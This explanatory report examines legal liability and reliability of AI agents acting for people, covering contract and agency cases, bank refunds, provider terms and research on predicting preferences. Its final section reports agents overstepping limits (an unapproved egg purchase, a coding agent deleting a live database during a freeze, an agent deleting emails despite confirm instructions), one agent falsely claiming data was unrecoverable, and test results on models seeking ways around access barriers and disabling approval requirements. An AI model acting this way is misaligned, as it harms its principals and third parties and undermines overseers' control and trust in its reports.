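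The majority's approach is risky for individual principals. If Nora's software paid a car dealer's software $120,000, she might have to prove what the dealer's programmer was thinking months earlier. The dissenting judge's approach would protect her much better. It isn't clear that the majority's approach would apply to AI agents, since both programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. A language model can respond to the same offer in different ways, and its developers may never have thought about cars. UNCITRAL considered a rule about the user's state of mind for its Model Law but left the matter to judges.

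In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that software employers used to screen job applicants discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed him to sue Workday, the software's provider, on the theory that the company, not its software, had acted as the employers' agent. The next year, the judge let Mobley pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether any discrimination took place.

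The case is mildly encouraging for principals because it suggests that a provider may be liable for its own part in decisions that customers delegate to it. But American discrimination laws expressly cover an employer's agents, and other areas of law may not have an equivalent rule. Suing the provider also doesn't excuse the employers, so a principal in their position could be sued too.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is about whether an AI agent may enter a website. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of breaking a federal anti-hacking law, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order in August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that this was the first federal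 appeals ruling on whether AI agents can legally access online platforms for their users.

The court thought Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claim because Perplexity's users, rather than Perplexity, had "accessed" the site. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, this was because Comet needs a user's direction before it can use Amazon. The court left its ruling in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, but the ruling concerned only a temporary order, and the lawsuit continues.

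The ruling protects people's ability to choose their shopping agent. It also treats the user as the person who accessed the website, which could count against them if the agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. Dickinson Wright notes that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, so a user who only asked the agent to buy something would still have a good defence in most cases.

### When an AI agent harms someone else

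Suppose Nora's AI agent is looking for a car and, on its own initiative, posts a false accusation of fraud against a dealer. The dealer wants compensation for the harm, and there is no contract to interpret.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So Nora can't defend herself just by saying that she never told the agent to write the post. But she isn't automatically liable. The dealer must still prove his claim, and she can argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the provider was more at fault.

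If he claims that Nora was careless, he has to show that she owed him a duty of care, that she failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, offered these ordinary rules as a starting point for harm by AI agents. They suit a private user fairly well, because liability depends on what the user did and not only on what the software did. Nora therefore has a better defence if this was the agent's first strange post than if it was the tenth.

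Two US senators have proposed a stricter approach to hacking. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would make developers liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards if they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent was capable of hacking.

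The bill was still a proposal in November. It could affect individuals, because Hawley has said he wants users to be liable when they deploy agents recklessly (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). It wouldn't affect the car purchase or the false accusation, since neither involves hacking. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is a different bill with a similar name. Its full title refers to access, gatekeepers and "nondiscriminatory transfer" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

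The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation from the manufacturer. It covers products, including AI and other software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The person harmed must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of private data. For example, if a defective AI agent turns off the heating in winter and the pipes burst, the homeowner may be able to claim from the agent's manufacturer. She can't claim just because the agent paid too much for a car, since the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. Most mistakes an agent makes with email and shopping will cause only financial losses.

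American courts may be moving in the same direction. Dickinson Wright mentions *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to go ahead.

### Asking the bank for a refund

If Nora has given her AI agent her debit card details, she may hope her bank will refund the $12,000. Regulation E, a US federal rule, requires banks to limit a consumer's losses from "unauthorized" electronic transfers. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days normally loses no more than $50.

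This probably won't help her. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, this is true even when the person goes beyond the consumer's instructions. So if Nora gives Tom her card to spend $10,000 and he spends $12,000, she is liable to the bank for the full $12,000.

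Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent isn't one. This doesn't help Nora, even though the exception applies only to a "person" who received the card. A transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer started it, and if the software doesn't count, the most natural conclusion is that Nora made the payment herself by using it. The bank could also argue that she gave her card details to the provider, which is an organisation and therefore a person, so the exception would apply. A transfer also isn't unauthorized if the consumer benefits from it, and Nora got a car.

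Nora has a better case if a criminal is involved. If he tricks her software into revealing her card details and then uses them, he has started the transfer without her authority. If he instead tricks the software into sending him the money, the bank can say that her own tool made the payment. The first case is much closer to an ordinary stolen card, though Nora loses the same amount in both.

For the same reason, disconnecting an AI agent may not be enough to protect her if the provider still has her card details. She should also tell the bank that the provider no longer has permission to use them.

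Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which usually limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But use counts as authorized if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A merchant could argue that Nora gave her AI agent at least apparent authority by saving her card in it.

### What the provider's terms say

Agency law gave Nora her claims against Tom, but her rights against a provider depend largely on a contract that the provider wrote.

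Meta's new terms for business customers, in force since 30 October 2026, show how one-sided such a contract can be. In them, Meta warns that AI features may make mistakes and makes customers "solely responsible" for the risks. The National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* points out that Meta builds and controls the model, while the customer who bears the risk has the least insight into how the model behaves. The terms apply to small businesses with a Facebook page or a WhatsApp Business account, but not to personal profiles used only for personal purposes.

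Suppose Amira, whose AI agent promised a supplier payment by Friday, also uses a Meta Business Agent to answer customers on WhatsApp. That agent tells a customer he can return a used product for a full refund, which isn't her policy. The customer can complain to Amira, and if he also sues Meta, she may have to cover Meta's legal costs under its separate terms for business AI. Those terms also bar her from recovering lost profits from Meta, as far as the law allows. A court might refuse to enforce some of these terms, but The National Law Review advises businesses to plan as if courts will enforce them.

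OpenAI's terms for its ChatGPT Business Hub, which opened in November 2026, also limit the legal claims a business can bring. After lawyers criticised the original terms, OpenAI narrowed them so that businesses now give up certain claims connected with their own Business Agent, including its use of customer data. One lawyer said in Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* that a customer could still sue for money, though this might not be entirely practical.

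Providers also set rules for using their software. Anthropic's updated policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and applies to individuals as well as companies, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). It requires human oversight for high-impact decisions that affect people's rights and wellbeing. If a landlord let Claude reject tenants without checking its decisions, he might be breaking his contract with Anthropic as well as treating the tenants unfairly. He would also find it harder to blame Anthropic for a bad decision that a person should have reviewed.

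These contracts can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to them. If Meta's software harms Amira's customer, her promise to bear the risk doesn't stop him from suing Meta. The EU's Product Liability Directive also prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude its liability under the directive, even to its own customers. A European homeowner whose pipes burst can therefore ignore a clause that makes her solely responsible for them, but Amira probably can't ignore one that makes her responsible for a refund she didn't want to give.

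## Can an AI agent tell what its principal would have decided?

Nora usually has to live with what her AI agent agrees to, so it matters how well the agent can guess what she would have wanted. Sweeney suspected that software is worse at this than people. The best evidence about people comes from medicine, where families often have to decide for patients who can't speak for themselves, and researchers have tested how often they correctly guess what the patient would want.

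### What a proxy should do when it doesn't know

In medicine, a surrogate is someone who makes decisions for a patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes three standards that surrogates in many Western countries are supposed to apply in order. If the patient left written instructions, known as an advance directive, the surrogate follows them. If she didn't, he uses substituted judgment, which means deciding as she would have decided. If he knows too little about her to do that, he uses the best interests standard, which means choosing whatever would be best for her.

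Not every jurisdiction uses this order. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act makes best interests the overall test, but surrogates must consider the patient's past wishes and values when deciding what those interests are.

Everyday proxies can use the same order. Suppose a supplier offers Amira's AI agent a 5% discount if she pays within a week. If she has told the agent to take such discounts, it should take this one. If she has never mentioned them but has turned down three similar offers because she was short of cash, it should probably turn this one down too, even if paying early would save her money. It should fall back on what would be best for her only if it can't tell what she would choose.

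*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the person would have decided, and a moral claim, that the proxy ought to decide the same way. A proxy can answer the question correctly and still be wrong to act on the answer. For example, an AI agent might correctly predict that Amira would have answered a rude email at midnight with an even ruder one, but she would probably be glad if it waited until morning. Experiments can only measure how well a proxy answers the factual question.

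### How often do surrogates get it right?

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants, so they test surrogates on imaginary cases. For example, they ask a healthy person whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if a stroke had left her in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine. They then separately ask her husband to predict her answer.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a 2006 review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates.

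A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), found a similar median accuracy of 71% in studies that included cases of dementia or other cognitive decline. Results varied widely, and two of the studies did find that earlier conversations helped. In a study of only 14 pairs, every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. Some surrogates may therefore predict incorrectly because they can't picture the illness, even if they know the patient well.

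These percentages can also make surrogates look better than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been slightly more accurate. Kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the study's four scenarios.

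*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further, claiming that surrogates predict what patients want no better than chance. That overstates the research overall, since chance would get a yes-or-no question right only half the time, but it is close to what the stroke study found.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule, based on surveys of the American public, could predict patients' choices without any knowledge of the individual patient. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she will refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the cases that suited the rule were easier.

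On hard medical questions, a competent human proxy is right about seven times in ten, and one who knew only what most people want might do almost as well. Real surrogates may do worse, because they are under stress and don't always try to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. But medical choices may be unusually hard to predict, because few people have practice deciding whether they want a ventilator. An assistant who has booked her boss's flights for years presumably predicts his choice of seat much more accurately.

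### Can software predict what patients want?

If a simple rule can predict a patient's choice as well as a surrogate can, a better statistical model might be more accurate than the surrogate. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use large surveys to estimate what someone of the patient's age, sex and background would choose.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a first working version. The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if her heart or breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, one from the kind of information in medical records, and one from richer data about her preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the people's own partners did.

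This is the most direct comparison between software and human proxies, but the software did only modestly well. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* reports that 65.2% of 1,469 older Swiss adults wanted CPR. The samples aren't identical, but guessing "yes" for everyone would probably have been right about 65% of the time. Partners in the Swiss survey could also answer "don't know", so some of the gap may come from partners who declined to guess, which is sometimes the right thing for a proxy to do.

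Critics of Rid and Wendler's idea objected that predicting a patient's choice from her age and background doesn't respect her as an individual. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalised version that uses a language model trained on material by or about the patient herself. This "digital psychological twin" could advise her surrogate. They haven't yet finished and tested a detailed prototype. They accept that irrelevant features of a question, such as its politeness, can change a language model's answer, but point out that wording affects people's answers too.

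### Digital twins

Other researchers have simulated individuals for use in surveys. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people and had it answer questions as each of them. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the simulations scored 83% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, compared with 74% when the model had only demographic facts. They scored only 66% on economic games, in which players decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger.

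People often answer the same question differently two weeks later, so the researchers divided each simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency. A score of 83% therefore doesn't mean that the simulations got 83% of the answers right. If someone gives the same answer to 80% of the questions and her simulation matches her on 68%, it scores 85%. This is a fair way to judge a simulation, but a principal would still bear the consequences of the 32% of answers that didn't match.

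The most thorough test so far gave less encouraging results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model their answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and spending. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. The researchers measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin chose 6, the twin was 83.3% accurate.

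| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The model did much better than random answers even when it knew nothing about the person. Adding the 500 answers improved its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, and the difference between full twins and those based on demographic facts could have been due to chance. Personal data did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins captured differences between people. But Peng and colleagues note that a correlation of 0.20 is about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

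Other studies have found similar results. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from Dutch survey panel members' earlier answers and compared the personas' answers with the same people's later ones. The personas helped match the overall pattern of answers but were of limited use for predicting individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a model can achieve a low average error by predicting how people usually score. Many of the models it tested did roughly that, and the most convincing exception, GPT-4, succeeded only for some personality traits.

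A proxy also has to know how strongly its principal holds each preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to play a certain kind of person reproduced broad priorities more reliably than the exact balance between them. Amira's agent might therefore know that she cares more about price than speed but misjudge whether she would pay £15 extra for next-day delivery.

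Peng and colleagues compared their twins with simpler simulations, so their results don't show whether a friend would have done better. A model could also do well on surveys and still be a poor delegate, because surveys are easier than much of what a proxy does. In a survey, somebody else has written the question and listed the possible answers. An avatar in a meeting has to notice that a remark affects the executive it represents, and then decide whether to speak. If the council amends the library proposal just before the vote, John has to work out whether Bill would still support it.

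### When a good average hides an expensive mistake

Suppose an AI agent makes 100 decisions for Amira that her instructions don't cover. In 90 of them, such as whether to confirm a delivery address, nearly everyone would want the same thing. In the other ten, such as whether to lend money to a struggling customer, people would disagree. An agent that knows only what most people want might get all 90 easy decisions right and half of the hard ones. It would be 95% accurate, but guessing in the cases where Amira most needs it to know her own preferences and where a mistake could do the most harm.

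People with unusual preferences face a greater risk. If Amira never lends money to anyone, an agent that assumes she is like most business owners will keep agreeing to loans she would have refused. She could lose a lot even if the agent's average accuracy across all users is high.

Sometimes the principal may not yet have a preference for the agent to predict. Amira may never have considered whether she would drop a loyal supplier to save 8%, and her decision might depend on whether she had just talked to her business partner or had a sleepless night. An AI agent's confidence about what she would choose would then be misplaced, so it should leave the choice to her unless the decision is urgent.

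Medical preferences can be unstable too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out that illness can change what people want so radically that, once they lose capacity, we have no true answer to check a prediction against. Even if a patient recovers and tells us what she would have wanted, the illness may have changed her mind. An everyday proxy's choices are easier to check, because Amira can tell her agent the next day that it made the wrong one.

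A stated preference can also rest on a mistake. In the Swiss survey in which 65.2% of people wanted CPR, only 9.3% correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving it outside a hospital, and those who overestimated the chance were more likely to want it. So a proxy could correctly predict a patient's answer and still choose something she would have refused after talking to a doctor. Sweeney's standard, what the principal would have done, doesn't specify whether she has had that conversation. For serious decisions, the informed choice seems the better guide, though it is harder to predict.

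### Does the proxy know when it is guessing?

A proxy can sometimes ask its principal when it is unsure, and this can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose three proxies would each get 80 of 100 decisions right. A wrong decision costs the principal £100, and answering a question takes £5 worth of her time.

- One proxy never asks. It makes 20 mistakes, which cost £2,000.
- Another knows that it is right 80% of the time but can't tell which decisions are hard. A £5 question is cheaper than a 20% chance of losing £100, so it asks every time, at a cost of £500.
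- The last is certain, and right, about 60 decisions and knows that it would be tossing a coin on the other 40. It asks only about those 40, at a cost of £200.

A proxy is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. People are often poorly calibrated. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over about their partners' wishes for the end of life. More than 80% felt that they knew these wishes "rather" or "very" well, but the share who answered correctly ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. Those who felt confident did give more accurate answers than those who didn't.

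In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 one to five of a patient's choices between possible kidney transplants and had it predict another. Given one choice, it was right 75.5% of the time and its average confidence was 75.6 out of 100. Given five, it was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was about 79.

That average doesn't show whether the model could tell easy predictions from hard ones, even though it looks like excellent calibration. The proxy that asks every time and the one that asks 40 times could both have an average confidence of 80%. The 605 patients were also synthetic. The researchers generated their choices from a statistical model of real patients' answers, and real people's choices may be less regular. Before relying on an AI agent's confidence, we would want to know how often it is wrong when it is nearly certain, and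 whether it stops to ask when it is less certain.

### How much risk would the principal take?

A proxy can know exactly what its principal likes and still choose wrongly for her. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine Nate and Kate, who both like a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The new restaurant doesn't take reservations, and each has a 50% chance of getting a table. Nate takes the chance, but Kate books the mediocre restaurant because she would rather be sure of a decent dinner. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't know that they would choose differently.

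Most people are more like Kate, at least with money. In one experiment that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, between 56% and 81% of participants avoided risk even when this lowered their average winnings. A standard way to design an artificial agent is to make it choose whatever has the best average result, measured by the goals its designers give it. If its only goal is to save money, such an agent will take chances that many of its users wouldn't.

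The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the right attitude to risk for a machine depends on whose proxy it is. Suppose Nora's AI agent can accept $100 off the price of a car or hold out for a 50% chance of $300 off, with a 50% chance of getting no discount. Holding out saves $150 on average, but Nora could reasonably prefer a guaranteed $100.

Suppose the provider has 100 users in Nora's position and must choose one policy for all of them. If every agent takes the certain discount, the users save $10,000 in total. If every agent holds out, they save $15,000 on average, and the chance that they save less than $10,000 is below one in a thousand. Holding out is clearly better for the provider, but about 50 users will get nothing, and the other users' savings don't help them.

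The provider's view is more convincing when strangers' lives are at stake. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers might stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such cases, staying in the lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. A regulator could hardly defend the extra 100 deaths by saying that drivers preferred to stay in their lane.

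Thoma thinks both views have drawbacks. If machines copy their users' caution, the overall results may be worse. But if they follow a policy that makes sense only across many users, it seems unfair to hold one user responsible for a choice she would have rejected. That is a good reason for an AI agent to follow Nora's attitude to risk when only her money is at stake, since she would bear the loss and can't average it out over 99 other people. A person who faces the same small gamble repeatedly, as Amira might when her agent haggles over hundreds of orders, has much more reason to accept the better average.

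Clatterbuck and colleagues think an AI system that represents its user, which they call a "proxy agent", should copy her attitude to risk as far as it reasonably can. An "off-the-shelf tool", in their terms, is one people use only to get good results. Its developers can set its attitude to risk, as long as users can see what they are choosing. Investment funds work like these tools. A saver can pick a cautious or an aggressive fund after seeing how much each has lost in a bad year, and nobody expects the fund to invest exactly as she would.

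An AI agent that writes to people in Amira's name is a proxy agent in this sense. If it threatens to leave a supplier to get a lower price, the supplier will think Amira is willing to take that risk. But copying her attitude requires knowing what it is, and Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that measurements of people's attitudes to risk are inconsistent across situations and methods. The philosopher Lara Buchak recommends that when we don't know someone's attitude, we choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. This would suit a new AI agent that is spending its user's money, though the agent would miss some bargains. Copying should also have limits, since a self-driving car shouldn't drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit just because its owner would.

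### Can an AI agent know more than a friend?

A defender of AI proxies could reply to Sweeney that an AI agent with ten years of its principal's email has more evidence of what the principal would decide than a friend does.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) raises a dilemma for this reply. She targets the personalised predictor that Earp and colleagues defend, but her argument applies to other proxies too. If a patient's records contain evidence of what she wanted, the people deciding for her can read it directly, in context. If they don't, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but at best one based on what similar people want.

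The dilemma is slightly overstated, because evidence can be indirect. GPT-4's predictions about kidney transplants improved when it was given more of a patient's earlier choices, which were very similar, but not identical, to the one it had to predict. The 500 answers that Peng and colleagues collected covered much more of each person's life but barely improved accuracy. So a long record isn't much help unless it covers similar decisions.

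An AI agent's biggest advantage over a friend may be that it can find what its principal has already said. Suppose Bill wrote in an email last spring that he would support Reed if Khan ever withdrew. John has never seen that email, but an agent with access to Bill's account could find it in seconds. The agent could then follow a known wish without needing substituted judgment.

An agent could also create such a record in advance. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that a predictor could draft a patient's advance directive for her to correct while she still can. Amira's agent could list 20 situations that might come up with her suppliers and what it would do in each. Correcting the list might take her ten minutes, and the agent could then follow the answers she approved instead of guessing.

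The evidence doesn't support Sweeney's premise about common sense if she meant that people are good at working out what someone else would choose and software is bad at it. Surrogates are wrong about three times in ten, and a statistical model has predicted people's choices better than their own partners did. Language models seem to capture a fair amount of what people in general want, which is a large part of common sense. They are much worse at capturing what makes one person different from another, which isn't quite the weakness she expected. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but better reasoning can't supply facts about Amira that nobody has recorded.

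Her premise is stronger if it is about noticing a gap. In all these experiments, the researchers told the software that there was a decision to make. Nobody tells a proxy this when its candidate is exposed as a fraud on the morning of the vote, so even excellent prediction software may never predict what the voter would now want.

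## How do AI agents go beyond their instructions?

Suppose Amira asks her AI agent to reorder packaging from her usual supplier and tells it to spend no more than £500. Even if it can predict her wishes well, three things can go wrong:

- It fills a gap in a way she would reject. For example, the plain boxes are out of stock, so it orders pink ones.
- It does something she has ruled out, such as spending £800.
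- Someone else misleads it into acting against her. A fraudster writes that the supplier has a new bank account, and the agent pays him.

Human proxies do all of these things too. Families misjudge what patients want, the beerhouse manager in *Watteau v Fenwick* bought cigars that the owners had forbidden him to buy, and criminals were sending fake invoices to human bookkeepers long before AI agents existed. But a person who breaks a clear rule usually knows he is breaking it, so the fear of losing his job may stop him. An AI agent may break a rule because the rule is no longer in the text it is working from, in which case threatening it wouldn't prevent the mistake.

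### Eggs, a database and an inbox

In early 2025, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use a web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", as he wrote in The Washington Post. Operator went beyond this request and bought eggs. The order cost him $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

When OpenAI launched Operator, it said that the agent should ask for approval before submitting an order, Futurism reported. Operator should therefore have checked with Fowler even if "have delivered" left it unclear whether he wanted to place an order. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The purchase was also a bad guess about what Fowler wanted, since he had asked for cheap eggs.

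In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent deleted a live database anyway, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

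The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back, as Vanlightly recounts. Lemkin lost time and had a very bad day, but the lasting harm was small. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the database for good. A human agent has a duty to tell his principal what she needs to know, and this case shows why that duty matters most just after something has gone wrong.

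In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw started rapidly deleting emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting (Fortune, 2026). She posted that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*). Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost a large part of her inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only an attempt to delete emails.

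Yue suspected that her inbox was too big. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long session OpenClaw compresses earlier material to make room, and an instruction can get lost. Yue had been fairly careful. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. A human assistant might forget an instruction too, but he would work through the inbox more slowly and would probably stop when she shouted.

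### A dating profile and an angry blog post

Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The agent arguably stayed within those instructions when it created a profile for him on the dating site MoltMatch and began screening potential dates. Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile didn't show who he really was (The Star's *Hot bots*, 2026).

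Luo had literally authorised his agent to use a dating site, since a dating site is a platform, but he hadn't expected it to. Sweeney's argument requires cases of this kind. The agent harmed Luo himself by describing him misleadingly in public. A friend given the same instruction would have known that people like to be asked before someone publicly presents them as single.

Another MoltMatch profile harmed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent, by using her photographs without her consent. An academic quoted in The Standard's *Hot bots AI agents create surprise dating accounts for humans* thought someone had probably linked an agent to a fake social media account with her pictures. If so, the agent may have done roughly what its user wanted.

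Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the free chart-drawing program matplotlib, was also a third party. PC Gamer reported that in February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to the code, and that he turned it down because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*).

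The agent's owner later came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up on Longterm Wiki, the owner had set the agent up as an experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. That purpose didn't include attacking a volunteer. But the owner left the agent running for six days after the post appeared and didn't explain why. That makes the owner much easier to blame than if he or she had switched the agent off after it misbehaved once.

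In this case the harm fell on Shambaugh and not on the agent's owner, the reverse of Sweeney's worry about personal risk. The agent had its own accounts on a system that kept the owner's personal data separate, and the owner switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. These measures kept the owner's reputation safe. The agent wasn't a full proxy in Floridi's sense, because it didn't represent anyone Shambaugh could identify. If we judged this arrangement only by the principal's losses, we would count it as a success.

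When the news site Ars Technica covered the attack, it attributed to Shambaugh sentences he had never written. It later admitted that AI had fabricated them. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the reporters' software couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI tools, and made up plausible quotations instead. If he is right, the software invented text where a human researcher would have reported that the blog was inaccessible.

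### How often does this happen?

Amira can't judge from these stories how likely her own agent is to misbehave. She would need to know how many errands agents complete without trouble, and incident reports don't include those. Incidents are also more likely to be reported when they happen to people with an audience. Fowler had a newspaper column, and Yue's mistake was newsworthy because of her job. Someone else whose agent bought overpriced eggs probably wouldn't have reported it. Some owners may also never discover what their agents have done.

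Tests let us calculate how often agents do something unwanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on office tasks involving email, web browsing and sales software. The table gives the percentage of tests with each unwanted outcome. In the columns marked "with rules", the model had instructions about when to ask the user for approval, as it normally does for customers.

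| Outcome | Sol | Sol with rules | Astra | Astra with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra did much better than Sol, and neither model destroyed anything once it had the rules. Still, an unauthorised transaction is what Nora fears, and Astra's rate was 4.3% even in the normal setting. OpenAI deliberately made the tests hard, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, so we can't assume Astra would get one in 23 ordinary purchases wrong. The comparison also includes no human assistants, some of whom would presumably have made the same mistakes.

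Another test in the system card measured how often models look for a way around a barrier, such as a message denying them access. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had removed the outside controls that might have stopped the models. But this behavior is worrying in a proxy, even if the agent is only trying to finish its task.

OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave in everyday work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent and had each model produce the next step, while another model simulated the software. A monitoring system then flagged bad behaviour. Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73 for actions that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", or worse.

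That is about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra. If Amira's agent handled 1,000 tasks a month at the same rate, it would take seven or eight actions a year that she strongly objected to. The rate for email and shopping could be quite different, because this one comes from programming tasks at an AI company. The monitor may also have missed some cases, since it relied partly on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI says has become less revealing.

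OpenAI says most of this behaviour comes from eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Under agency law, by contrast, Tom may do only what he reasonably believes Nora wants. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for an automatic helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper more permissions than it needed and turned off the requirement that each action be approved.

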